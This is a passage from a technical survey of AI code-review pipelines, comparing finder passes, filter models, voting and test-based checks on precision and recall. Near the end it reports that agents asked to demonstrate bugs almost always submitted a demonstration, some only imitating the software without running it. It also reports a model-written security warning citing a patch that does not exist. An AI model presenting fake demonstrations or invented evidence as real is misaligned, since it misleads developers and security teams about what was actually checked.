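| Baseline | 72 | 170 | 30% | 53% |
| Heavy | 84 | 328 | 20% | 62% |
| Added by heavy | 12 | 158 | 7% | 9 points |

Just two independent passes with 53% recall would have found 78% of the bugs. The heavy configuration also produced 170 more findings for 12 more bugs, so a developer would have to check about 14 extra findings for each extra bug. At five minutes each, that takes about 70 minutes, which is more than catching an ordinary bug saves in the earlier examples.

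Results varied by about six bugs between runs, so the true gain could be noticeably larger or smaller than 12. Some of the extra candidates were paraphrases of the same bug, which a pipeline could merge before anyone read them. Kodus didn't make the heavy configuration its default, but later offered it to users who accept more noise for a deeper review.

SWR-Bench's merged reviews avoided this loss of precision. When another model call combined the reviews from ten passes into one report, recall more than doubled and precision, calculated from the published scores, stayed at about 17%. The merging step evidently discarded many candidates as well as combining them, so it already acted as a filter. Merging five passes by Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly better balance of precision and recall than one pass by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about two-thirds of the price.

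#### Keeping the passes separate

Review passes are more useful if they don't all follow the same line of reasoning. An early version of Cursor's reviewer ran eight passes in parallel, each with the changed code in a different order. *Adversarial Review* (2026) runs three critics in parallel, without showing any of them the others' output, and prompts each to work out what a correct solution would do before reading the proposed one.

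Asking for another look in the same conversation may not help. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a single review in the session that had produced the work found 28% of the errors. When the model reviewed the work twice in that session, it found 23% and reported slightly more false findings. A review in a fresh session found about the same share of errors as the single same-session review, with better precision.

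A pipeline should also record which pass produced each finding. Cursor's early reviewer discarded bugs that only one pass had found, treating agreement as a sign that a bug was real. Kodus couldn't test that idea because its merged list didn't show which pass each finding came from. But agreement is only weak evidence. Farrag reran critics on 167 correct programs they had wrongly rejected, and the critics rejected 139 of them again.

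### Different models

A second model may notice faults that the first always misses, but different models also miss many of the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would have. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole set.

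The overlap depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) notes that the share of cases in which every model fails limits how well any combination can do. That share was 5% on a set of mathematics problems, but every one of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. These models were answering questions rather than looking for faults, and a pipeline would still have to recognize which model was right.

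Dong's twenty pooled readings from three models flagged 48% of faulty programs and 36% of correct ones. That is a d′ of about 0.3, so the extra recall came with proportionally more false alarms than it did when one model reread the programs. Four readings by a model with stronger reasoning flagged 33% of faulty programs and 11% of correct ones, a d′ of about 0.8. Improving the finder may be a better use of money than adding more finders, although Dong's matched comparisons didn't establish that the stronger model did better on both rates at once.

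### Specialised finders

Developers can also assign each finder one type of fault to look for, such as security holes or slow code. The evidence for this is mixed. SWR-Bench tested a tool in which one agent looked for formatting problems and another for functional defects, and the two then debated. The tool averaged 18% recall and 6% precision, compared with 20% and 9% for a single simple prompt. The debate may have caused some of the difference, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation.

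Parallel experts in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) caught every vulnerable sample, the same recall as a critic that flags everything, but they also flagged 119 of 130 harmless samples.

A single well-chosen specialist may be enough. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), one specialist caught all six faulty patches and wrongly rejected none of six sound ones. A full panel also caught all six faulty patches, but took almost three times as long. Another version used rules to pick specialists automatically, and it missed one faulty patch because the rules selected nobody to review it. Six faulty patches are too few to rank the methods, but the miss shows that automatic selection can introduce errors of its own.

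The delivery company DoorDash divides the work by depth instead of by type of fault. A "scout" model marks suspicious areas of a change for stronger reviewers to investigate. On 105 past pull requests, Claude Opus 4.8 found 115 real problems working alone and 504 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its scout. Using the scout cost about six times as much, and weighted precision was 87%, compared with 90% without it.

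Much of that extra coverage was of less serious faults. The scouted system caught 51% of low-severity problems, compared with 4% when GPT-5.5 reviewed alone, but its recall of high-severity and critical problems was almost unchanged, at 53% compared with 52%. Adding a scout didn't always help, and GPT-5.5's severity-weighted recall fell from 31% to 20% when another instance of GPT-5.5 scouted for it.

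### More context

Missing context causes many false findings. When the SWR-Bench team examined 100 false positives about functional faults, they attributed 48 to the critic ignoring the surrounding code. In one case, the critic warned that unpacking a variable might crash the program, although the same change had ensured the variable was a tuple, which is safe to unpack.

More context improves recall less when the critic has already read the faulty line without recognizing the problem, as with `Kernel#open`. When Kodus pushed its reviewer to inspect more of each pull request, the share of known bugs that appeared among the candidates rose from 37% to 53% with Gemini Flash but fell from 46% to 40% with Gemini Pro. Kodus also gave its agent a tool for tracing which functions call which, but the agent never used it in about 600 tool calls.

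Context can produce false objections if the critic can't tell which part it is meant to review. Dong had auditors check individual steps of scientific programs. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem, the auditors flagged 69% of correct steps across eight readings, sometimes because a step didn't solve the entire problem. Naming the step as the task and marking the rest as background cut this to 36%. The share of faulty steps flagged fell less, from 88% to 73%.

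### Repeated checks of proofs

Repeated checking also works fairly well on proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, check a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and reject it as soon as any check finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 300 olympiad-level solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 68% to 84% but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%. Majority voting over repeated checks barely changed the results. A majority vote will usually discard an error that only one check in five finds.

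Some of the apparent false rejections were the graders' mistakes. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that graders had marked correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected, and found that the model had identified a critical error in 10 and a minor one in 6. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were unfounded, so repeated passes by a weak critic can add many false objections.

Dividing the work helps only if each part can be understood on its own. Kodus's recall fell from 36% to 31% when it judged each block of changed code separately. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a proof as modules that each state their own premises and conclusion, then checks every module. This found more errors at each level of precision than checking the original proof as a whole. Errors can still arise in how the parts fit together,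 so *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for mathematical research, also reviews the assembled proof for changed definitions, omitted cases and results used under the wrong assumptions.

### What a candidate finding should contain

For a filter to check a candidate objection, the objection needs a location, the passage it objects to, a concrete way the work could fail, a confidence level and a severity. A vague objection such as "the loop looks wrong" gives the filter little to check. The table shows two of the objections to the `average` function in this form, with invented confidence levels.

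| Field | Skipped first score | Supposed loss of the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Line 3 | Line 5 |
| Quoted evidence | `range(1, len(scores))` | `total / len(scores)` |
| Failure scenario | `average([4, 6])` returns 3.0, not 5.0 | `average([0, 7])` returns 3, not 3.5 |
| Confidence | 95% | 60% |
| Severity | High | Medium |

The failure scenario turns each objection into a prediction that someone can test by running the function. The first comes true and the second doesn't. Requiring a scenario would also expose empty advice. Vague comments, such as suggestions to "verify" new logic without naming a flaw, made up 16% of the false positives that the SWR-Bench team examined. But the finder should be allowed to leave the field blank, or it may drop real faults that it can't yet demonstrate.

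The quotation lets a simple program check that the disputed text exists. The location is also needed to post the objection, because a review comment has to attach to a changed line. Kodus found that its pipeline had been silently discarding approved findings that it couldn't match to a changed line, and fixing this recovered 11 real bugs in one test. Confidence and severity need separate fields so that the filter can set a threshold for each.

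In a proof, the location is a claim or section. When one section misuses a result from another, *Stellar Colosseum* has the critic name both. The counterpart of a failing input is a case that satisfies a step's premises but not its conclusion. One olympiad proof examined by Barkallah and colleagues showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, then treated this as meaning that all its nonzero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. For a factual claim in an essay, a source that contradicts it can serve as the test. An objection that an argument is unpersuasive may have no such test, so the filter's judgment is little more than a second opinion.

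## The second stage: filtering objections with another model

A filter only removes candidate objections, so it can lower recall but never raise it. It should raise precision, though, and two numbers determine how good this tradeoff is.

### The arithmetic of filtering

Let s be the share of true findings that the filter keeps, and f the share of false ones. If every true finding describes a different fault, then

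recall after filtering = s × recall before

true findings ÷ false findings after filtering = (s ÷ f) × the same ratio before

A filter with s equal to f leaves precision where it was and simply loses findings.

Kodus's baseline and permissive ("heavy") runs can serve as an example. If a filter kept 90% of true findings (s) and 15% of false ones (f), s ÷ f would be 6.

| Run | True findings | False findings | Precision | Recall |
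|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, unfiltered | 72 | 170 | 30% | 53% |
| Baseline, filtered | 65 | 26 | 72% | 48% |
| Permissive, unfiltered | 84 | 328 | 20% | 62% |
| Permissive, filtered | 76 | 49 | 61% | 56% |

The filtered permissive run beats the unfiltered baseline on both measures. Compared with the filtered baseline, it catches about 11 more bugs and adds 24 false findings. About 31% of these extra findings are right, above the 21% threshold worked out earlier for an ordinary bug. When neither run is filtered, only 7% of the permissive run's extra findings are right.

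These figures overstate how well the permissive run does, because they use the same s and f for both runs. The baseline missed the 12 extra true findings, so they are probably subtler, and a second model is more likely to reject them. If the filter keeps only half of those 12, about 20% of the extra findings that get through are right, just under the threshold. If it also lets through 30% of the extra false findings, the share falls to 11%. A team deciding whether to loosen its finder should therefore measure s and f on the added candidates.

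### Yes-or-no validation

In the simplest design, a second model either keeps or discards each comment. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer used at ByteDance that works this way. The system splits a code change into blocks and adds the surrounding function to each. A model called RuleChecker, trained on 219 review rules, then proposes comments. A second trained model, ReviewFilter, filters them, and a last step removes near-duplicates.

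ByteDance added ReviewFilter because RuleChecker still reported nonexistent faults after further training. One of its comments to a developer recommended removing the underscore from a variable name that had none.

On 1,397 test cases, the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the precision figures as 54.5% and 67.1%.) The first set of figures implies that the filter kept about 87% of true findings (s) and about 61% of false ones (f), so it multiplied the ratio of true to false findings by only 1.4. A filter with those rates would raise the precision of Kodus's permissive run from 20% to just 27%.

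The test may also overstate how well the filter works. RuleChecker and ReviewFilter are both versions of ByteDance's Doubao model, and Doubao also judged whether each comment matched the known fault. If the filter and the judge make the same mistake, the test counts it as a success.

In production, people checked samples of the comments. Over 18 weeks, precision after filtering rose from 35.6% to a peak of 75%. Precision before filtering rose from 27.9% to 62.6%, so most of the improvement came from RuleChecker, the model that finds the problems.

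Sun and colleagues also used 400 further comments to compare three ways of training the filter to answer: with only a verdict, with reasoning and then a verdict, or with a verdict and then its reasons. The third is as fast as the verdict-only version because the system can stop reading after the first word. The share of false findings kept is calculated from the published rates, which imply that about half of the comments were valid.

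| Output order | Precision | True findings kept | False findings kept | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 63.3% | 77.5% | 45% | 1.7 s |
| Reasons, then verdict | 65.8% | 81.8% | 43% | 31 s |
| Verdict, then reasons | 77.1% | 69.0% | 21% | 1.7 s |

ByteDance chose the third version because the company values precision over recall. That version was stricter than the verdict-only filter and better at telling valid comments from invalid ones, with a d′ of about 1.3 compared with 0.9. Learning to write reasons apparently improved the filter's verdicts, even though it gives the verdict before the reasons. The middle row's figures are less certain, because the published share of comments discarded doesn't fit that row's precision and recall.

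### Scores with a cut-off

If the filter gives a score, a team can change the threshold without retraining. An early example is the Microsoft tool in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023), which filtered proposed code fixes rather than objections. GPT-3.5 wrote ten fixes for each flagged file. The stronger GPT-4 then rated the fixes that passed an automatic check, from strong reject to strong accept. The ratings cut false positives by 25.8%. The plugin on Anthropic's *Code Review* page has five reviewers examine a pull request from different angles, scores each finding from 0 to 100 for confidence, and posts only high-confidence findings, with a default threshold of 80.

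The score depends on what information the filter has. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a model only the review comment and the changed lines, and asked it to rate how well the lines supported the comment, from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (unsupported or contradicted). In their example, a change makes a user look-up run in the background, and the comment warns of an SQL injection although the change contains no database query. On code from the software company Atlassian, the best version detected unsupported comments with a precision and recall of 0.85, and each check cost less than a cent on average. The judgments agreed with developers' reactions about 67% of the time.

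A filter that checks only the changed lines can reject correct warnings. If a change breaks something in another file, a correct warning about it refers to code the filter doesn't check, and the filter is told to treat such references as a sign that the warning is made up. A comment that refers only to the changed lines can also be wrong about what they do.

#### A reviewer with several roles

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, combined scores with most of the other filter designs, in a system for the C++ code behind a short-video service:

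1. Three reviewers read the code and propose comments. Each comment gets three scores from 1 to 7: whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake, and how serious the problem is. Low scores mean a nitpick, a fake problem or a trivial one.
2. The system discards any comment that scores 4 or less on either of the first two questions. It ranks the rest by seriousness and keeps the top five from each reviewer.
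3. A "meta-reviewer" merges the lists and drops comments that only one reviewer made.
4. A "validator" goes back to the code, scores the remaining comments on the same three questions, and filters them again.

The researchers chose the cut-off of 4 by judgment, and developers in a pilot were happy with it. They tested the system on the changes that caused 45 past faults that had lost the company money. The table shows the filters' results with LLaMA 3.1 405B and one of the system's more detailed selections of surrounding code.

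| Stage | Faults caught | Average share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37% | 94% |
| After the score cut-off | 33% | 92% |
| Ten most serious comments | 33% | 91% |
| Five most serious comments | 26% | 90% |
| Three most serious comments | 18% | 90% |
| Three reviewers, merged | 31% | 88% |
| Three reviewers, merged and validated | 20% | 75% |

The false-alarm rates are overstated because any comment that isn't about the known fault counts as a false alarm, even if it is correct. But the ranking still did poorly, since cutting the list from ten comments to three lost almost half of the faults and barely changed the share of false alarms. The seriousness score evidently didn't put the damaging faults near the top.

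The validator removed more false alarms, but it also threw out five of the 14 faults that reached it. Lu, Jiang and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to context carried over from earlier stages, slightly wrong line positions, limits on input length and random variation in the scores.

Results varied greatly depending on which model filled both roles. With Mistral Large, the validator kept all 12 faults and lowered false alarms from 91% to 87%. With Qwen2, it discarded six of 18 faults and false alarms stayed at 91%, so the filter did little better than deleting comments at random.

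Pairing a small model with a large one worked only when the large one was the validator. With the small LLaMA (70 billion parameters) as reviewer and the large one as validator, the system caught eight faults, with 56% false alarms. With the roles reversed, it caught one fault. With the large model in both roles, it caught nine, with 75% false alarms. On this evidence, a team that can use a large model in only one role would do better to make it the validator.

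The experiment also gives some direct support for a permissive first stage. With the validator in place, three reviewers caught nine faults, compared with five for one reviewer, while false alarms rose from 69% to 75%. Adding reviewers improved the researchers' combined measure of recall and precision when the validator was used, but worsened it otherwise. However, the difference in faults caught was only four.

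### Attempts to refute a finding

A model asked whether a finding is correct may just agree with it. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues in which model judges recognized 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Agarwal's pipeline, which looks for security flaws and errors in technical standards, therefore includes agents instructed to disprove each candidate finding.

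In the first stage, one agent argues that a suspected flaw is real and two argue that it isn't. The two opponents see the claim but not the first agent's reasoning, so that they don't adopt its assumptions. One refutation grounded in the code is enough to reject the claim. Claims that aren't rejected go to three more opponents with differing amounts of context, then to an actual test, and finally to a critic from another model family.

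The pipeline rejected roughly 79% of about 171 candidate findings. The first stage removed 63%, and the second removed 42% of what was left. The surviving findings led to four registered vulnerabilities and several accepted fixes. But a high rejection rate is only good if the rejected findings were false, and Agarwal didn't measure recall or test the pipeline with individual stages removed. The method also changed during the campaign.

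Letting any one opponent reject a finding makes the filter very strict. If each of five opponents wrongly refutes a true finding 10% of the time, independently, only 59% of true findings survive. Agarwal gives a real example from lcms2, a colour-management library. Agents unanimously rejected an overflow bug because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file, which an attacker could hardly deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the bug more serious, found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the bug became a registered vulnerability.

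Opponents can also fail to refute a false finding. In an earlier campaign on the encryption library OpenSSL, all ten reviewers confirmed a flaw that doesn't exist. They had assumed that a message with valid padding must yield the real key, which is untrue for the altered messages an attacker would send.

### Votes

Several filters can also vote. If three filters each keep 90% of true findings and 15% of false ones, and err independently, a majority vote keeps 97% of the true ones and 6% of the false ones. But if half of the false findings that pass one filter also pass the other two, no voting rule can remove that half without also rejecting true findings that all three accept.

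A formula from survey statistics, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies to AI judges, shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The nine judges had a φ of 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.2. However many judges a team adds at that correlation, the total never exceeds 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

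The best single judge also roughly matched the panel of nine on one set of questions (71.8% accuracy against 72.0%) and beat it on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). The judges were deciding how pairs of sentences relate, and the correlation may be different for code findings. Still, letting weaker filters outvote one good filter may not help.

Requiring two finders to agree, as Lu, Jiang and colleagues' meta-reviewer does, also tends to discard subtle faults, because often only one finder lists them.

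### Duplicates, ranking and caps

ByteDance's system removes paraphrases of the same finding by turning each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouping comments with similar numbers, and keeping one from each group at random. This can also hide real faults. If two functions lack the same safety check, the comments about them will be nearly identical, and a developer who sees only one comment may fix only one function.

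Kleene, a reviewer that the company GA technologies runs on developers' own machines, handles duplicates more carefully. According to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), it merges them into one short comment but keeps a separate record of each original, so someone can still recover the second fault if the merge was a mistake.

Ranking and caps come last because they depend on how many findings remain. A cap saves the reader time without anyone judging whether each finding is true, so it works well for nitpicks and badly for serious faults, unless the ranking is much better than the one in the test by Lu, Jiang and colleagues.

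### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic's hosted reviewer combines several of these designs. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation from 2026, multiple agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings "against actual code behavior" to remove false positives. The system merges duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines of code.

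Each finding has one of three labels: "Important" for a bug to fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that the change didn't introduce. A separate section, collapsed by default, explains how the system verified the problem. The reviewer never blocks a change. A review takes 20 minutes on average and typically costs $15 to $25, depending partly on how many candidates need verification.

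Teams can adjust the filter in `REVIEW.md`. They can limit a review to five nits, for instance, or require any claim about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line, "not an inference from naming". They can also suppress new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through repeated rounds of style comments.

The system adds these instructions to every agent's prompt, including the prompts of agents that look for bugs. For less important folders, the documentation suggests a rule such as "only report if near-certain and severe". This could make the bug-finding agents cautious as well as the filter, which would bring back the problem that separate stages were meant to solve.

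A related command that runs on a developer's own machine varies its strictness with the effort level. At low and medium effort it reports only the highest-confidence findings, while higher levels cover more and may include doubtful ones.

Anthropic says its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the hosted reviewer's findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99%, because engineers may ignore some wrong findings without marking them. Anthropic hasn't published results with and without the verification step, so s and f are unknown.

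### When the filter shares the finder's errors

The main objection to all these designs is that the filter may make the same errors as the finder. Every false candidate is an error the finder has already made, so if the filter is a copy of the finder, f is likely to be much higher for these candidates than for false claims in general.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, they tested 37 models as checkers of answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right before checking. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and generally largest when it checked answers from another model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

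Training models to reason widened the gap, making the Qwen models better at checking other families' answers and worse at checking their own. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. A finder that already questions each objection before reporting it may likewise leave little for a second pass by the same model to catch. However, the study covered answers, not objections to someone else's work.

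A filter from another model family still has to be good at filtering. Xiang and colleagues had Claude and Codex review programs that Claude had written. The results differed on 14 tasks, and Claude's review gave the better result on 12 of them. Those reviewers rewrote programs instead of filtering findings, but the results for large and small LLaMA validators also suggest that the filter's ability matters.

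A model from a different supplier may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, on rubric-based grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

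*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) looks more encouraging because it reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. But these overlaps could still be well above chance, so they don't show that the errors are independent. If two models each got 15% of items wrong independently, both would be wrong on only about 8% of the items that either got wrong. The paper also reports that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks, often treating optional conditions as requirements.

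Agarwal's results suggest that a critic from a second model family is most useful as a late check. That critic rejected only about five candidates, but all of them had passed every earlier stage. In work on the file-system library libfuse, it also found errors in three of 19 fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues also found larger gains on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A second model may therefore be a reasonable filter for objections to a calculation or a step in a proof, but a weaker one for objections to a factual claim in an essay, unless it can look up the source. It can also wrongly confirm an objection when it lacks a relevant document. In a review of the C++ language standard, several agents from one model family confirmed a supposed defect that was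 a deliberate decision, recorded only in a list of changes between drafts.

### Lost findings and unreliable confidence

Readers notice when a filter lets a false finding through, but they never see the true findings it rejects, so a team can only find those by keeping the rejected candidates. Kleene, for example, records comments that its reviewers withdrew but never shows them to the developer.

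Even with a record of rejected candidates, measuring how many true findings the filter loses takes work. In the filtered version of Kodus's permissive run, the filter rejects 287 candidates, about eight of them true. A random sample of 50 would contain one or two true findings, too few to tell an s of 90% from one of 80%. Running the filter on findings already known to be true is more efficient, if they include subtle ones. ByteDance's filter kept about 87% of true findings overall but only 77% of those about code defects, the category that includes logic errors and crashes.

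Confidence scores can mislead too, as the curl team found with Mythos's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Models can agree and still be wrong. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Severity ratings can also be inflated. The opposing agents lowered the original rating in eight of the nine cases Agarwal measured. Farrag lists confidence thresholds among the possible remedies for false rejections, but nobody has yet tested these remedies on that study's programs.

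A team can still make scores usable by checking a sample of findings in each score range. If 55 of 100 findings scored between 80 and 89 turn out to be right, the team should treat a score in that range as a 55% chance that the finding is right. The team has to repeat the check whenever the finder changes, because the share of false candidates changes too.

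## Filtering objections with tests and executable evidence

A filter that only reads an objection can repeat the finder's mistake. Running the program avoids this if the objection contains a prediction that could turn out false, such as the earlier claim that `average([0, 7])` returns 3.

Some predictions take a fraction of a second to check and others take hours, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones:

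1. Search for the passage that the objection quotes.
2. Look up the facts it relies on, such as what the documentation promises or what a patch changed.
3. Run the program on the input that supposedly triggers the fault.
4. Repeat the run in a clean copy of the software, and check that a real user could supply that input.

The second check would have stopped at least one published security warning. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) reports on a warning about the database SQLite that the company JFrog believes a language model wrote. The warning described a patch to a particular file, but a comparison of the two versions of SQLite shows no change to that file.

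*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) measured how much each successive step filters out. The system takes a bug report and tries to produce a script or input that triggers the bug. One agent checks the report's facts against the code and documentation. A second writes and runs the demonstration, and a third reruns it in a fresh environment without seeing the second's reasoning.

Averaged over two versions of the system, the fact-check accounted for 72% of the false reports rejected, the attempt to reproduce the bug for 21%, and the rerun for the rest. One false report, on the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime, claimed that copying zero bytes from a null pointer was unsafe. The first agent compared two versions of the Rust documentation and found that the rule had changed. This early check still relies on a model's judgement, and the version that rejected more reports at this step also rejected more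 true ones.

### The fix-guided filter

Jin and Chen designed a filter for the false rejections that their explain-and-fix prompt produced. It uses the critic's proposed fix as a test of the critic's objection:

1. The critic rejects a program and writes a corrected version. The filter leaves acceptances alone.
2. GPT-4o generates extra test inputs from the task's description and examples.
3. The filter runs the original and the corrected program on the benchmark's tests and the generated inputs.
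4. It keeps or reverses the rejection according to the results.

| Original program | Corrected program | Likely explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Reversed to "accept" |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke a working program | Reversed to "accept" |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real fault | Rejection stands |
| Fails | Fails | The fix or the generated tests are wrong | Critic tries again |

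In the last case, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests alone and shows the critic which ones failed. If two more rounds don't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

Suppose a critic rejects a fully corrected `average` because of the division, and changes the last line to `float(total) / len(scores)`. Both programs give the same outputs, so the filter rightly reverses the rejection. Now suppose the program still crashes on an empty list, and the critic points this out and adds the missing check. If no test or generated input is an empty list, the two programs again give the same outputs, and the filter reverses a correct rejection.

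The filter greatly reduced false rejections in Jin and Chen's experiment. The table gives averages over their five models. The rates for buggy programs were calculated from the published results.

| Test set | Correct programs rejected, before | After | Buggy programs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
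| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

Acceptance of buggy programs rose most on QuixBugs, which Jin and Chen attribute to its shallow tests.

#### Farrag's retest

Jin and Chen's filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer of new code usually wouldn't have. The MBPP tests also never called their assertions, as the label audit found. Farrag therefore reran the filter on newer models' rejections with different sets of tests.

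| Tests available to the filter | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Tests as released | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| Hidden tests, with the MBPP assertions called | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Examples from the task description | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| The same examples, also used to generate inputs | 8.6% | 1.2% |

In the last row, the model that generated inputs saw only examples available to a reviewer. In the other filtered rows, it also saw an example test from the benchmark.

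Hidden tests added almost nothing, partly because the MBPP tests are the same as the public examples and most QuixBugs tasks have no hidden tests. But even on HumanEval, where nearly every task has extra hidden tests, they never changed a decision. Most of the filtering came from comparing the two programs on generated inputs, which a developer could also do for new code.

With the hidden tests, the filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct. In 39 of the 62, the fix behaved identically to the original on every generated input, and in the other 23 the fix failed where the original didn't. Jin and Chen's filter had removed more than half of the false rejections on every test set.

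Many of the rejections that Farrag's filter kept were justified. In 82 cases, the original program and the fix gave different outputs on some generated input. Farrag compared the outputs with the written requirement, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the supposedly correct original in only 2. The differences appeared on inputs such as very large integers, non-English characters and lists with repeated values.

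The filter also reversed some justified rejections. Of the 195 rejections, 58 were of programs in which later checks confirmed no defect, and the filter reversed 30 of those. Its other 32 reversals were of programs with real defects. The filter therefore kept about 77% of the justified rejections (s in the previous section) and 48% of the unjustified ones (f), so s ÷ f was only 1.6.

It did far better on programs with planted bugs, where it reversed 11 of roughly 2,700 correct rejections. Planted bugs tend to break ordinary inputs, while the overlooked defects in the "correct" programs often showed up only on unusual ones. Results on planted bugs may therefore make a test-based filter look safer than it would be on mature code, where the obvious bugs have already been fixed.

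### Showing test results to the critic

A simpler approach is to run the tests first and give the critic the results. Farrag did this with the examples in each task description. For each example, the critic saw what the program returned, what it should have returned and whether the two matched.

This lowered false rejections under the explain-and-fix prompt by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7) and lowered acceptance of buggy programs by 0.5 points. After Farrag corrected the labels, the drop in false rejections was 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. A capable model can probably work out by itself what a short function returns on a printed example, and many of its objections concern inputs that the examples don't cover.

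Stronger evidence may help more. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tests reviewers of software repairs written by AI agents. According to Farrag's summary, five of the six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable repairs when they saw the official test results instead of unchecked evidence, and two then judged every repair correctly. But the official tests also determined which repairs counted as acceptable, so the results effectively gave those reviewers the correct answers. Farrag also cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which simply telling two AI judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

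A critic that can run code won't necessarily use it to test its objections. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent review 300 HumanEval programs with Python available. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the original program in only one review. It accepted no buggy programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. A prompt for such an agent should ask it to run the original program on the input that supposedly makes the program fail.

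### Reproduction before reporting

Several bug-finding projects now report a suspected bug only after someone has reproduced it. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes such a rule at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. A candidate counts as a finding only when a self-contained demonstration triggers the failure in the real code and works for someone who didn't write it. For each candidate, the agent must also state in advance which property should hold and what observable result would show that it doesn't, so the agent can't settle for "this looks risky".

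The browser maker Mozilla changed its approach for similar reasons. In its early experiments, models such as GPT-4 read risky code without running it and produced too many false positives to use at scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a newer system that builds and runs test cases, and dismisses suspected bugs it can't reproduce. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla doesn't say what share of reports failed its checks.

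The check must not depend on the agent's account of what happened. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, a security-testing tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities. XBOW confirms its findings with deterministic checks instead of a language model.

Zhao and colleagues gave agents 96 true and 96 false bug reports and asked them either to demonstrate each bug or to say that they couldn't. In the table, a report counts as kept if the agent submitted a demonstration, even if it didn't work.

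| System | True reports kept (s) | False reports kept (f) | s ÷ f | True reports with a working demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 96% | 1.0 | 45% |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 71% | 15% | 4.9 | 65% |
| Codex alone | 91% | 85% | 1.1 | 49% |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 66% | 4% | 16 | 64% |

The plain agents almost always submitted something, so their demonstrations were nearly useless as a filter. Some only imitated the software's behaviour in a separate program and never ran the actual code. AnyPoC's separate checks fixed most of this but cost about twice as much, at $5.02 per report with Claude Code compared with $2.42.

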